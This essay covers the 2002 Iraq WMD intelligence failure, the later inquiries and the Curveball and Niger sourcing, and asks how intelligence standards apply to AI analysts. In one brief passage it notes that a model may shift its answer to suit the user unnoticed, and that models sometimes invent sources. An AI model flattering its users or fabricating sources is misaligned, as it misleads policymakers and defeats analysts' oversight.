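# The Iraq weapons intelligence failure and its lessons for governments that rely on AI analysts

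## The 2002 assessments, what was found afterwards, and who investigated

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told the president and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a program to make nuclear ones. The British government had published similar claims a week earlier. In March 2003 the two countries led an invasion of Iraq, with these weapons as their main public justification. Search teams then spent more than a year looking for the weapons and found neither stockpiles nor active programs. The presidential commission that investigated, known as the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments. Governments have since begun to give AI systems part of the work that analysts did in 2002, and whether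 those systems would make the same mistakes depends on what the mistakes were.

### How a report reaches a policymaker

Some intelligence officers collect information and others analyze it. Collectors get it from people (human intelligence), intercepted communications, satellite pictures, technical sensors and public sources. They send out raw reports. A raw report is often a single person's account, and it may be incomplete or even planted by the other side. Analysts read the raw reports from all these channels together, decide what to believe, and write reports called finished intelligence for policymakers and military commanders.

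The WMD Commission counted fifteen US agencies and offices that do some of this work. A few of them, and two British bodies, matter most for Iraq:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) does both jobs. Its Directorate of Operations ran human sources, while its analysts on Iraqi weapons worked largely in a center with the unwieldy name of Weapons Intelligence, Nonproliferation, and Arms Control, or WINPAC. In 2002 the CIA's head, George Tenet, also led the whole group of agencies as Director of Central Intelligence.
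- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) writes assessments for the military and had its own collectors of human intelligence.
- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) analyzes and does not spy.
- The Department of Energy, which holds most of the government's expertise on nuclear technology, has a small intelligence office.
- In Britain the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) collects human intelligence abroad, and the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) agrees the assessments that go to ministers.

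Intelligence agencies also receive reports from liaison services, which are foreign agencies that share their intelligence, and they may never meet the sources. The United States was in that position with Curveball, the Iraqi defector whose account was the basis for most of the biological weapons judgment.

The agencies address large questions in a joint judgment called a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). Their representatives meet to agree on the text, and an agency that disagrees can print its dissent. The NIE opens with a summary called the Key Judgments. Policymakers also get shorter, quicker reports, above all the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning.

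In March 2001, U.S. intelligence agencies received reports that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum alloy tubes, and they obtained samples from a seized shipment. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. Energy Department specialists thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets. Both groups circulated papers making their case. When the agencies met in 2002 to prepare the National Intelligence Estimate, most sided with the CIA, while the Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented. Policymakers received the majority view along with the dissents.

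### The judgments and the findings

Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), in September 2002, during a debate about going to war. It was the first NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later inquiry. The agencies published the classified text on October 1. Three days later Tenet issued a public paper with much less detail and, according to the committee's chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, almost identical key judgments. In July 2003 the White House declassified parts of the original, and King (2003), a congressman from New York, entered them in the Congressional Record to defend the president.

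After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group coordinated the search for the weapons. It reported in September 2004, and an addendum the following April did not change its conclusions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. The WMD Commission compared the estimate with the Survey Group's results in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq. The table below shows the estimate's judgments beside those results, with the confidence levels the agencies gave.

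| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Stated confidence | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding its program and, if left unchecked, will probably have a weapon this decade | Moderate | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq has biological weapons, mobile plants to make them, and a program mostly larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | High | Iraq destroyed its weapons and probably its remaining agent in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
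| Chemical | Iraq has chemical weapons, has resumed production, and probably holds 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | High that Iraq had them; "probably" for the quantity | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
| Drones | Iraq is developing drones probably meant to deliver biological agent | No level listed | Drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
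| Missile range | Iraq has missiles that fly beyond the UN limit of 150 km | High | Correct |
| Scud missiles | Iraq keeps a covert force of up to a few dozen | No separate level | None after 1991 |

For the nuclear program, "reconstituting" meant that Iraq was restoring its ability to enrich uranium. The agencies thought Iraq could build a bomb within several months to a year if it bought enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium abroad, but probably not before 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. INR dissented. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and might be making a limited effort to get them, but it found no compelling case for a full program and declined to predict when Iraq could have a bomb. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its program.

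The Survey Group concluded that Iraqi centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991, that the country's nuclear skills had decayed since, and that an 81-millimeter rocket best explained the tubes. But shortly before the war Iraq was accepting lower-quality, locally made tubes for the same rockets, so it was unclear why it kept ordering such precise ones from abroad. The investigators attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

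Earlier assessments had said that Iraq *could* have biological weapons, but the NIE said that it *has* them. The agencies added that the mobile plants could within three to six months match Iraq's entire output from before the Gulf War, and that there was an even chance that the program included smallpox. The Survey Group found that Saddam had ordered the stocks destroyed in 1991 because UN inspections were more intrusive than he had expected. However, Iraq hid a production plant at Al-Hakam for some years, until it was demolished under UN supervision in 1996. In spring 2003, coalition troops captured two trailers that the CIA at first took for the mobile plants, but they were almost certainly hydrogen generators.

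The estimate of chemical stocks had also jumped. Earlier in 2002 the agencies put the stockpile at 10 to 100 metric tons and had no evidence of large-scale production. In October they raised the low end of the range to 100 tons and added that Iraq had made much of the stock within the past year. After the war the Survey Group investigated eleven sites where analysts had suspected chemical shipments. It searched in depth the two with the strongest prewar indications and found no chemical munitions at either. It also interviewed 30 of roughly 60 key Iraqi chemical weapons scientists, all of whom denied any chemical weapons work since 1990. Denials from people with reason to fear prosecution prove little alone, but these were consistent with what the searchers found. The dozens of chemical munitions that were recovered all dated from before the Gulf War. Hundreds more from that period remained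 unaccounted for, but munitions that old do not support an estimate that described recent production.

The Survey Group's findings at least partly supported the agencies' view of Saddam's intentions, though the agencies were badly wrong about what weapons he had. The group judged that he never gave up his intention to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended.

The Air Force's intelligence director also dissented from the drone judgment, because he thought the small size of Iraq's new drone pointed to reconnaissance. He was right. The aircraft could have carried biological agent, but the Survey Group found no sign that Iraq intended to use them that way. The estimate had also warned of a possible threat to the United States itself, citing an Iraqi attempt to buy American route-planning software with mapping data. In early March 2003, the CIA backed away from that warning and told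 policymakers that the purpose of the purchase was an open question. Iraqi officials later told investigators that the software had come in a package with the autopilots.

The agencies' judgment about missile range is the only one in the table that was clearly correct, but they combined it with a claim that Iraq had a covert Scud force, which did not exist.

Britain made its public case in a dossier published on September 24, 2002, and based on JIC assessments. The dossier claimed that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa and could deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Both claims became notorious, and the Survey Group later found no stockpiles of these weapons. The JIC had been more careful than the American majority about the aluminum tubes. It agreed that a modified tube would work in a centrifuge but noted that no definitive intelligence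 tied the tubes to a nuclear program.

### The inquiries and their limits

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported first, on July 9, 2004, after a review that began in June 2003. Its report ran to more than 500 pages and compared the NIE's claims with the underlying raw reporting. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the committee found that the main judgments on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons either overstated the reporting or were not supported by it, while the judgments on missiles were supported. The committee left the politically harder questions to a second phase, including whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence and what the Pentagon's policy office had been doing with its own intelligence.

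Lord Butler's committee followed with its report on July 14. Butler had been Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and Prime Minister Tony Blair had appointed the committee. In five months it reviewed prewar British intelligence on Iraqi weapons, the gaps between that intelligence and the postwar findings, and coverage of the weapons trade in other countries. Stinson (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found that the dossier put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear, and that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without clarification. The committee's remit excluded the political decision to go to war. It blamed no individual, and Blair's opponents called its findings the "no blame" report.

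The WMD Commission is usually called Robb-Silberman after its chairmen, the former senator Charles Robb and the federal judge Laurence Silberman. President Bush created it by executive order on February 6, 2004, and it delivered its report on March 31, 2005. *Iraq Intelligence and Nuclear Evidence* (2004) lists Senator John McCain and the president of Yale among its nine members. No earlier American inquiry had seen more of the agencies' work. The commission saw every document the agencies had used for their judgments on Iraq, including articles from the President's Daily Brief, and its members and staff interviewed hundreds of officials. The Survey Group, rather than the commission, was responsible for establishing whether the weapons had existed.

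But the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received. It interviewed policymakers only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. This is a large omission, because Bush was the chief reader of the intelligence and had also written the commission's mandate. Some critics held that an inquiry that ignored policymakers' actions was bound to be of questionable value, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*. That seems too harsh for what the commission did examine, since its account of how the agencies handled their sources does not depend on what the White House did next. The limit matters much more for the commission's statement that it found no evidence of political pressure.

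The Senate committee published the second phase of its inquiry in five reports between September 2006 and June 2008. The best known, from June 2008, compared major speeches by Bush and his senior officials with the intelligence available at the time, a comparison the Robb-Silberman commission was not authorized to make. This method can show that a statement went beyond the written intelligence, but not what a briefer told the speaker in private.

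Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which the British government set up in 2009, was the last to report, in July 2016. It had by far the widest remit, covering British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including the decision for war, the intelligence behind it and the occupation. It read cabinet-level papers and questioned Blair in public. It could not compel witnesses, did not rule on whether the war was legal, and examined American decisions only as they related to British ones. The United States never held an equivalent inquiry into both intelligence and policy.

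### Whether the agencies could have done better

Defenders of the agencies ask how any analyst in 2002 could have concluded that Saddam had no such weapons. He had used chemical weapons before, and he had lied about his programs and obstructed UN inspectors for years. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that he was still hiding something. Even a superb spy might not have helped, because according to the Survey Group only a handful of his closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy his stocks. Kerr reports that John McLaughlin, the acting Director of Central Intelligence in July 2004, conceded that the estimate's Key Judgments lacked adequate qualifications but argued that anyone who read the whole document would find plenty to debate.

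The commission accepted much of this. In *Case Study* it faulted nobody for starting from the hypothesis that Iraq had kept some weapons, and it acknowledged that doubts would have remained even if the agencies had recruited one of Saddam's confidants. It argued that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and, more importantly, more candid about what they did not know. It said that an estimate openly based on Iraq's past conduct would still have been mistaken but far easier to defend. Instead, the agencies had presented weak secret reporting as confirmation.

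The text of the estimate supports the commission. The agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, yet expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons. McLaughlin is right that the admission was in the estimate, but it did not lower the confidence level, which is what a busy reader remembers.

The agencies could also have been less wrong, at least on some subjects. Dissenting agencies came closer to the truth about the nuclear program and the drones in the same document. No agency dissented on chemical or biological weapons in the Key Judgments, so the better comparison there is with the agencies' own earlier work. In December 2000 they had written that credible reporting from a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. They overrated the source, but they did tell readers there was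 only one.

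## What AI systems do in intelligence agencies today, and the standards they must meet

The CIA and other agencies that contributed to the 2002 estimate now use AI for parts of an analyst's job. Many of the newer tools rely on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to summarize documents, answer questions and write drafts. Such a system counts as an AI analyst if it sorts, summarizes, drafts or judges intelligence, whether or not a person approves the result. The public knows about this work mostly from speeches by senior officials, who gave few details and had an interest in presenting their agencies as modern.

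### What officials have disclosed

At a Washington conference on April 9, 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. In the coming years, the CIA will build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. These will draft key judgments, edit text for clarity, check drafts against the agency's standards, help sort incoming material, and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

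Ellis promised that the AI coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments. Drafting a judgment includes deciding which qualifications to keep, which is thinking, and an analyst who starts from a finished draft has to notice what it leaves out. McLaughlin conceded that the Key Judgments of 2002 lacked adequate qualifications.

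Accounts of the AI-generated report differ on how much of the work AI did. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico story, describes the report as fully autonomous, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline. But *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the nonprofit that hosted the speech, calls the report "AI-assisted". None of these accounts quotes Ellis on this point. There is no public information about the report's subject, the model that wrote it, the material the model read, whether an analyst edited the text, or whether a policymaker received it. There are also no public error rates for the CIA's AI projects.

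Officials have been more specific about using AI to sort information. In 2025 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, used AI to screen sensitive documents before releasing tens of thousands of pages on the Kennedy assassinations, according to MarketBeat's *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work*. The Decoder reports that the CIA's AI projects included translation and data processing. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) reports that the FBI was using AI to help identify and prioritize tips, and that the CIA's open-source branch had given analysts a chatbot for searching public material.

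Much less is on record about Britain. Semafor reports that MI6 was already using AI in 2024 but does not describe the uses. SCSP reports that Sir Richard Moore, a former MI6 chief, spoke at the April conference about acting faster on battlefield information. Neither account mentions the Joint Intelligence Committee or the drafting of its assessments.

American leaders want faster adoption. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) told technology companies on June 30 that the agency used to need up to 24 months to buy a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security. He now aims to complete most purchases within six months. He said the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", but added that "only people can decide which path to follow". Course correction suits tools whose mistakes show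 up quickly, but in the Iraq case the agencies learned how wrong they were only after an invasion.

President Trump had called for similar speed on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directed agencies to give national security staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay" and from more than one vendor. The published text also requires that the systems be reliable and controllable, and it gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing them. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The memorandum also does not directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI requires, as a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026) noted.

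### Three degrees of reliance

The word "use" covers very different arrangements. They differ in what a person still checks before a policymaker reads the result.

| Degree of reliance | What the system does | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and summarizing | Selects, translates or condenses material for an analyst | Confirmed at several agencies |
| Drafting under human sign-off | Writes text that an analyst checks and answers for | The CIA plans it for all its analytic platforms; the extent of present use is unknown |
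| Autonomous judgment | Reaches conclusions that go to policymakers without an analyst's review | Unconfirmed; accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated report conflict |

Even if a model wrote every word of the CIA's report, that would not show that it formed the judgments autonomously, because a person may have chosen the question, picked the sources and read the text before it was distributed.

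Sorting determines which reports an analyst sees, which makes it riskier than it looks. She can correct a bad summary by opening the original report, but she is unlikely to open a report that the system ranked near the bottom of a list of thousands.

Human sign-off protects readers only to the extent that the reviewer is careful. Speakers at the April conference warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's confident output. An analyst who approves a fluent draft after a quick reading has in practice left the judgment to the machine, even though her name is on the draft. SCSP reports that Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, argued at the conference for letting analysts experiment broadly while keeping unrefined output away from policymakers. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide when output is refined enough.

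### The rules written after Iraq

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies in place of the CIA's head. As McMahon recounts, the act also required the new director's office, ODNI, to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. Reports had to be timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources, and analysts had to follow proper methods, which the agencies call tradecraft. The WMD Commission did not report until March 2005, so its findings could influence only the more detailed rules that followed the act.

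The main standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI first issued in June 2007. The last of its five general standards requires analysts to apply nine tradecraft standards. Five of the nine correspond closely to weaknesses in the 2002 estimate.

| Directive 203 tells analysts to | What the agencies did in October 2002 |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of their sources | Presented weak secret reporting as confirmation |
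| Express and explain uncertainty | Gave high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons, with "little specific information" on the stockpile |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Did not make plain how much they were inferring from Iraq's past conduct |
| Analyze alternatives | Left the rocket explanation for the aluminum tubes to dissenting agencies |
| Explain changes in their judgments | Went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it has them |

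The other four concern relevance to the reader, clear argument, accuracy and the use of visual material. Nobody can check accuracy on the day a report goes out. The standards other than accuracy mostly govern candor, so an estimate could meet them and still be wrong.

Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the reports behind their statements and to describe the quality of those sources. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard on citing public and commercial information, and Federal News Network reports that it includes instructions for citing AI-generated reporting and generative AI services. These citations show readers that AI was used. But a citation to an AI service does not identify the reports the service drew on, which readers would need to discover that a claim came from a single defector.

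A directive specifically about AI followed in January 2025. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires that AI systems, when relevant, allow staff to comply with Directives 203 and 206. Its other main provisions for analysis are:

- Staff remain accountable for analysis that they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings.
- Recipients must learn, for example through a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies may withhold the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods.
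- Agencies must audit their systems periodically and keep outputs traceable to inputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

The exception to the notice rule is broad for the CIA, because much of what it writes must protect sources and methods. The directive's rules on managing risk incorporate a memorandum that President Biden's administration issued in October 2024, but President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded that document and its associated guidance. Trump ordered a new governance policy within 90 days and told agencies to revise their own rules to match. The directive's provisions on accountability and sourcing do not depend on the rescinded text, though agencies could still change them in that revision.

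### Where the rules assume a human author

ODNI wrote Directive 203 for human analysts. Its stated purpose includes their duty to pursue rigor in their "analytic thinking and work practices". McMahon, a government intelligence analyst, points out that the directive does not explicitly address the role of technology.

This hardly matters for some standards, such as whether a report states a confidence level. But to separate information from assumptions, an author must be able to report what they assumed, which people do imperfectly. A language model can list assumptions on request, but the list may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer. McMahon therefore wants agencies to require that a system's explanation correctly reflect the process that generated the output, a principle from the US standards institute NIST that is demanding for a language model.

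To protect independence from politics, the directive provides for an ombudsman to whom analysts can bring concerns about bias or pressure. That safeguard relies on a person noticing the pressure and objecting. But a model may adjust its answer to suit the user without anyone complaining, so the agency would have to look for the change itself.

McMahon worked out what a generative AI tool would need to do to satisfy two of the nine standards, those on assumptions and on alternatives. It would have to link every finding to a source document, mark which words it took from that document, and report facts before characterizing them. In his example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy run red lights, drive the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. Reporting only that the man drove "evasively" would replace the observations with an interpretation. The tool should list what he did,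 then say that this may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, and cite a source for that claim. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool must revise its conclusion. It must also offer a plausible alternative explanation and say why it is weaker, to meet the standard on alternatives.

Under this scheme, the aluminum tubes' alloy and dimensions were facts, "centrifuge tubes" was a characterization, and artillery rockets were the rival explanation. McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to meet both standards and proposes an experiment to test this.

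### What tests have found

No agency appears to have published the results of testing a language model against Directive 203. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit asks, as an open research question, how anyone could verify a model's objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources when identical inputs can yield different outputs and models sometimes invent their sources. The CIA plans to have AI check drafts against tradecraft standards, which makes the lack of published results more awkward because the checker itself would need testing.

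The nearest substitute comes from cybersecurity, where analysts also draw conclusions about hidden adversaries from incomplete evidence. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests models on the routine work of these analysts. The models had to judge whether each of 488 articles was relevant, follow leads across 55 web pages, and then draft a structured report that named the likely attacker, assigned a confidence level and made recommendations. The criteria, which came from analysts, included factual accuracy and whether the stated confidence was appropriate, both of which are close to standards in Directive 203.

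*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the models handled the first stage adequately and did worse at each later stage. None drafted complex attributions to a level that analysts would accept. The survey rates the test as the most realistic of those it covers, but notes that it comes from a single organization, which has not fully published its experts' criteria.

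A bigger problem is that the tested models are well behind what agencies could buy in 2026. They included GPT-4o and o3-mini, along with versions of GPT-4o and its smaller variant that the researchers had trained further on security data. The test also did not cover AI agents that can search and revise over many steps. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) reported a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with even older models. They summarized documents well but struggled to propose sensible connections between them, and in one case merged two people because their names were similar. These results support using such models to sort material while distrusting their conclusions, but they cannot show whether current models still have the weakness.

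### The argument inside the profession

Intelligence officers have been debating these tools in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to replace the sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with a system in which all three happen at once and adjust to each other. Policymakers would get information sooner, but analysts would lose the pauses between steps, when they can go back to the collector and ask who the source is.

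A more modest hope is that AI could improve record-keeping. A finished report normally omits the hypotheses the analyst rejected and her doubts about her sources. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion piece on the national security website The Cipher Brief, argues that AI could make it practical to keep all of this in a searchable log that others can audit. Another opinion piece on the site argues that AI can test competing hypotheses at a scale that analysts never had time for. It also calls for tradecraft standards to cover the data a model received, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. Both benefits are directly relevant to the faults of 2002, but they depend on someone reading the log. A record alone may not be enough, since the estimate that members of Congress received in October 2002 already included dissents.

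The CIA's *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 2 (Extracts, June 2026)* (2026) has a section on AI, in which Kenneth Malphurs's essay *We Have Been Here Before* compares the AI question with an earlier one about computers. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, because agencies have absorbed databases and automated translation. But those tools mostly changed how much material reached analysts and how fast. A language model can also suggest how to frame a question and which explanations to consider, before an analyst has formed her own view. Junior analysts who rely on it for that may get less of the practice and criticism that teach them to judge evidence.

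*AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, defines intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot watch a foreign government deliberate or inspect its missiles, so they entrust an agency with observing and making sense of the world for them. An agency that passes part of this work to a model delegates it again, and the policymaker then relies on an analyst who may not have read the underlying reports either. Curveball's reporting already involved an extra delegation of this kind, to the liaison service that handled him.

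Intelligence sources can also use AI. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the journal's March issue, urges the CIA to watch for fabricators who do. Someone who invents an account of a weapons program has to supply technical detail he does not have and keep his story consistent across interviews, and a language model can help him do both.

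## How reports from an unchecked source were accepted

Curveball invented his story, but it included enough engineering detail to convince CIA analysts, and it matched what they already suspected. No American agency had established who he was or whether he had been in a position to see what he described.

### From a refugee center to the estimate

In November 1999 an Iraqi in his late twenties flew to Munich on a tourist visa and applied for asylum. Drogin and Goetz (2005), in *The Curveball Saga*, reconstructed his case from interviews with about 30 current and former intelligence officials and other experts. The man first told immigration officers that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. After they sent him to a refugee center near Nuremberg, he said instead that he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological agents. Germany's foreign intelligence service,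 the BND, assigned him two case officers and a team of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. Several hundred Iraqi refugees arrived in Germany every month, and the BND had reason to be wary of their claims. A former DIA official who helped debrief about 50 of them said that most of what they offered was garbage.

The BND refused to let American officers question the source, saying he would not speak to Americans. It sent its debriefings to the Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA's unit for human intelligence. According to *Case Study*, this unit distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In them he claimed that Iraq had several mobile production units and that one had been making biological agents since 1997.

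Curveball's statements were translated and summarized more than once before they reached the CIA. The Germans usually interviewed him in Arabic through a translator, but he sometimes spoke English and later mixed in German. The BND wrote summaries in German. A DIA team in Munich translated these into English and wrote its own summaries, which DIA headquarters staff passed to the CIA's weapons center, WINPAC. CIA artists then turned his rough sketches into detailed drawings, which analysts also studied. At least one important detail was lost in this process. Lord Butler told Drogin and Goetz that incomplete German reporting had led the British to assume that the trucks could make weapons-grade agent. Curveball had described only a liquid slurry, which was unsuitable for bombs or warheads.

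American analysts began using the reports within months. By spring 2000 the information had reached senior policymakers, and the agencies soon raised their assessment of Iraq's biological program. In October 2001 WINPAC wrote that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. A year later the National Intelligence Estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Curveball had given the agencies nothing new in the meantime, since he had largely stopped cooperating in 2001 after Germany granted him asylum.

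### The early warnings

Four warnings reached the CIA before the agencies wrote the estimate.

The first warning came from a doctor working for the CIA, the only American who met Curveball before the war. Curveball had apparently said he was present at an accident that killed several of his coworkers, and in May 2000 the BND let the doctor take a blood sample to look for signs of exposure or vaccination. The test was inconclusive. But the doctor, whom the Germans introduced as one of their own, noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a bad hangover. He was not even sure that the man "was who he said he was" (Prados 2007, *The Record on Curveball*). WINPAC's analysts heard that Curveball might be an alcoholic and kept using his reports. His English should have worried them more, because the BND had given his lack of English as one reason Americans could not meet him,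 so at least one of its statements about him was false.

In early 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The CIA's Directorate of Operations shared this with WINPAC's analysts but not with analysts outside the CIA. The other agencies that approved the estimate therefore knew less about the source than the CIA did.

The third warning, also in 2001, concerned the story itself. Curveball had described the route that trailers took in and out of the Djerf al-Naddaf site, southeast of Baghdad, but two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across it. According to *Case Study*, analysts set this aside because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account, which seemed plausible. They also speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. UN inspectors who visited in February 2003 found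 a solid six-foot wall around most of the building.

In April 2002 a foreign intelligence service that also received Curveball's reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said because of the technical detail. But it had found inconsistencies, was not convinced that he was "a wholly reliable source", and thought that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. The service, which Drogin and Goetz identify as Britain's MI6, continued to back his reporting officially, and WINPAC's analysts kept their confidence in him.

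The commission acknowledged that the early signs pointed more to instability than to dishonesty. A source who drinks, disappears and quarrels with his handlers may still be telling the truth. But his temperament could not explain the wall, and the British message had directly raised the possibility of fabrication. The commission concluded that the analysts should have been more skeptical and should have said so in the estimate. Blunter warnings began around the time the estimate went to press.

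### Why a plausible story was not enough

Defense HUMINT officials told the commission that their unit was a "conduit" for the reports and had no duty to vet the man behind them. In their view, source validation was the analysts' job, and if analysts believed the information, the source was valid. The commission rejected this, as the Senate committee had before it. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent, technically possible and compatible with the access the source claims, but somebody else has to find out whether he had that access. The table sets out the parts of validation listed in *Case Study* and what the agencies did about each.

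| Question | Who can answer it | What happened with Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| Is the story consistent and technically possible? | Analysts | WINPAC judged it plausible in early 2000, and specialists confirmed that the design was feasible |
| Did he have the access he claimed? | Collectors | Defense HUMINT did not try to find out |
| Is he reliable, and what does he want? | Collectors | Warnings reached the CIA, but Defense HUMINT made no assessment |
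| Does someone else control him? | Collectors | Defense HUMINT made no assessment; the CIA's postwar inquiry found no sign of outside control |

Defense HUMINT could not interview Curveball, which made him harder to assess. But it should still have tried, as the CIA's own collectors routinely did with sources they could not meet.

WINPAC's analysts compared Curveball's account with earlier reports and satellite images, and they found it logical that Iraq would have moved production onto trucks in 1995 to evade inspectors. But a good invention would have passed the same tests. Curveball was an engineer who had worked at the Baghdad center where he said the program was based, and UN inspectors had speculated about mobile germ factories as early as 1992. When an analyst later argued that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, an operations officer replied that Curveball could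 have found them there too.

A plausible story is weak evidence that a defector is genuine, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one in ten defectors who describe a secret weapons program really worked in it. Nine in ten of the genuine ones give a technically plausible account, but so do six in ten of the fabricators, because they are also engineers. Only about one in seven defectors with plausible accounts is then genuine. Suppose instead that investigators check employment records, and that nine in ten genuine defectors pass but only one in twenty fabricators does. Two thirds of those who pass are then genuine. A test is useful to the extent that liars fail it more often than honest witnesses do, but the analysts had chosen to test for technical plausibility, which a capable liar could fake.

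In the estimate, analysts called Curveball a defector "deemed credible" by the agencies. According to *Case Study*, this apparently meant only that his reporting was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

Curveball may have claimed much less access than Washington assumed. His German handlers told Drogin and Goetz that he never claimed to have made a biological agent or seen anyone else do so. He could not name the microbes and had visited only one of the six sites he listed. The handlers also said that he had only heard rumors of the fatal accident, whereas the commission found that he had claimed to be there. By 2005 the Germans had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from the war, so their version calls for some caution. But David Kay, who led the postwar weapons search and had read the file, agreed that Curveball had nothing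 to do with production. American analysts needed the interview transcripts to settle what he had claimed, but they had only summaries.

After the invasion, investigators found Curveball's personnel file. He had been a junior trainee, and the center had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when the accident supposedly happened. Collectors could hardly have obtained Iraqi government files in 2000, but they could have looked for his former colleagues abroad. DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report* says that, by his own account, the BND confronted him with denials from his former boss and continued to take him seriously even after he backed away from his story. He is a poor witness, but if this is true, the BND directly tested his access and disregarded the result.

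Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, still insisted in 2005 that his story was true. In February 2011 he told the Guardian that he had fabricated it to bring down Saddam, in an interview republished by Common Dreams (2011). The CIA had guessed instead that he wanted permanent asylum. That motive fits better with his loss of interest once he had asylum. Some CIA officers had also noticed that his memory improved while he was seeking residence and deteriorated afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. His confession should not be trusted automatically any more than his original claims, and the case against him rests on the records.

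### The forged papers from Niger

Curveball's past would have been difficult to check, but the CIA took months to do even the easy check of the documents behind the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger.

In late 2001 and early 2002, a liaison service gave the CIA three reports about a uranium deal. One included the purported verbatim text of a July 2000 agreement for 500 tons. The reported deal was consistent with 1999 reporting that an Iraqi ambassador planned to visit Niger. As with Curveball, this consistency made the new claim look more reliable than it was, since a forger who knew of the visit could have invented a story to fit it.

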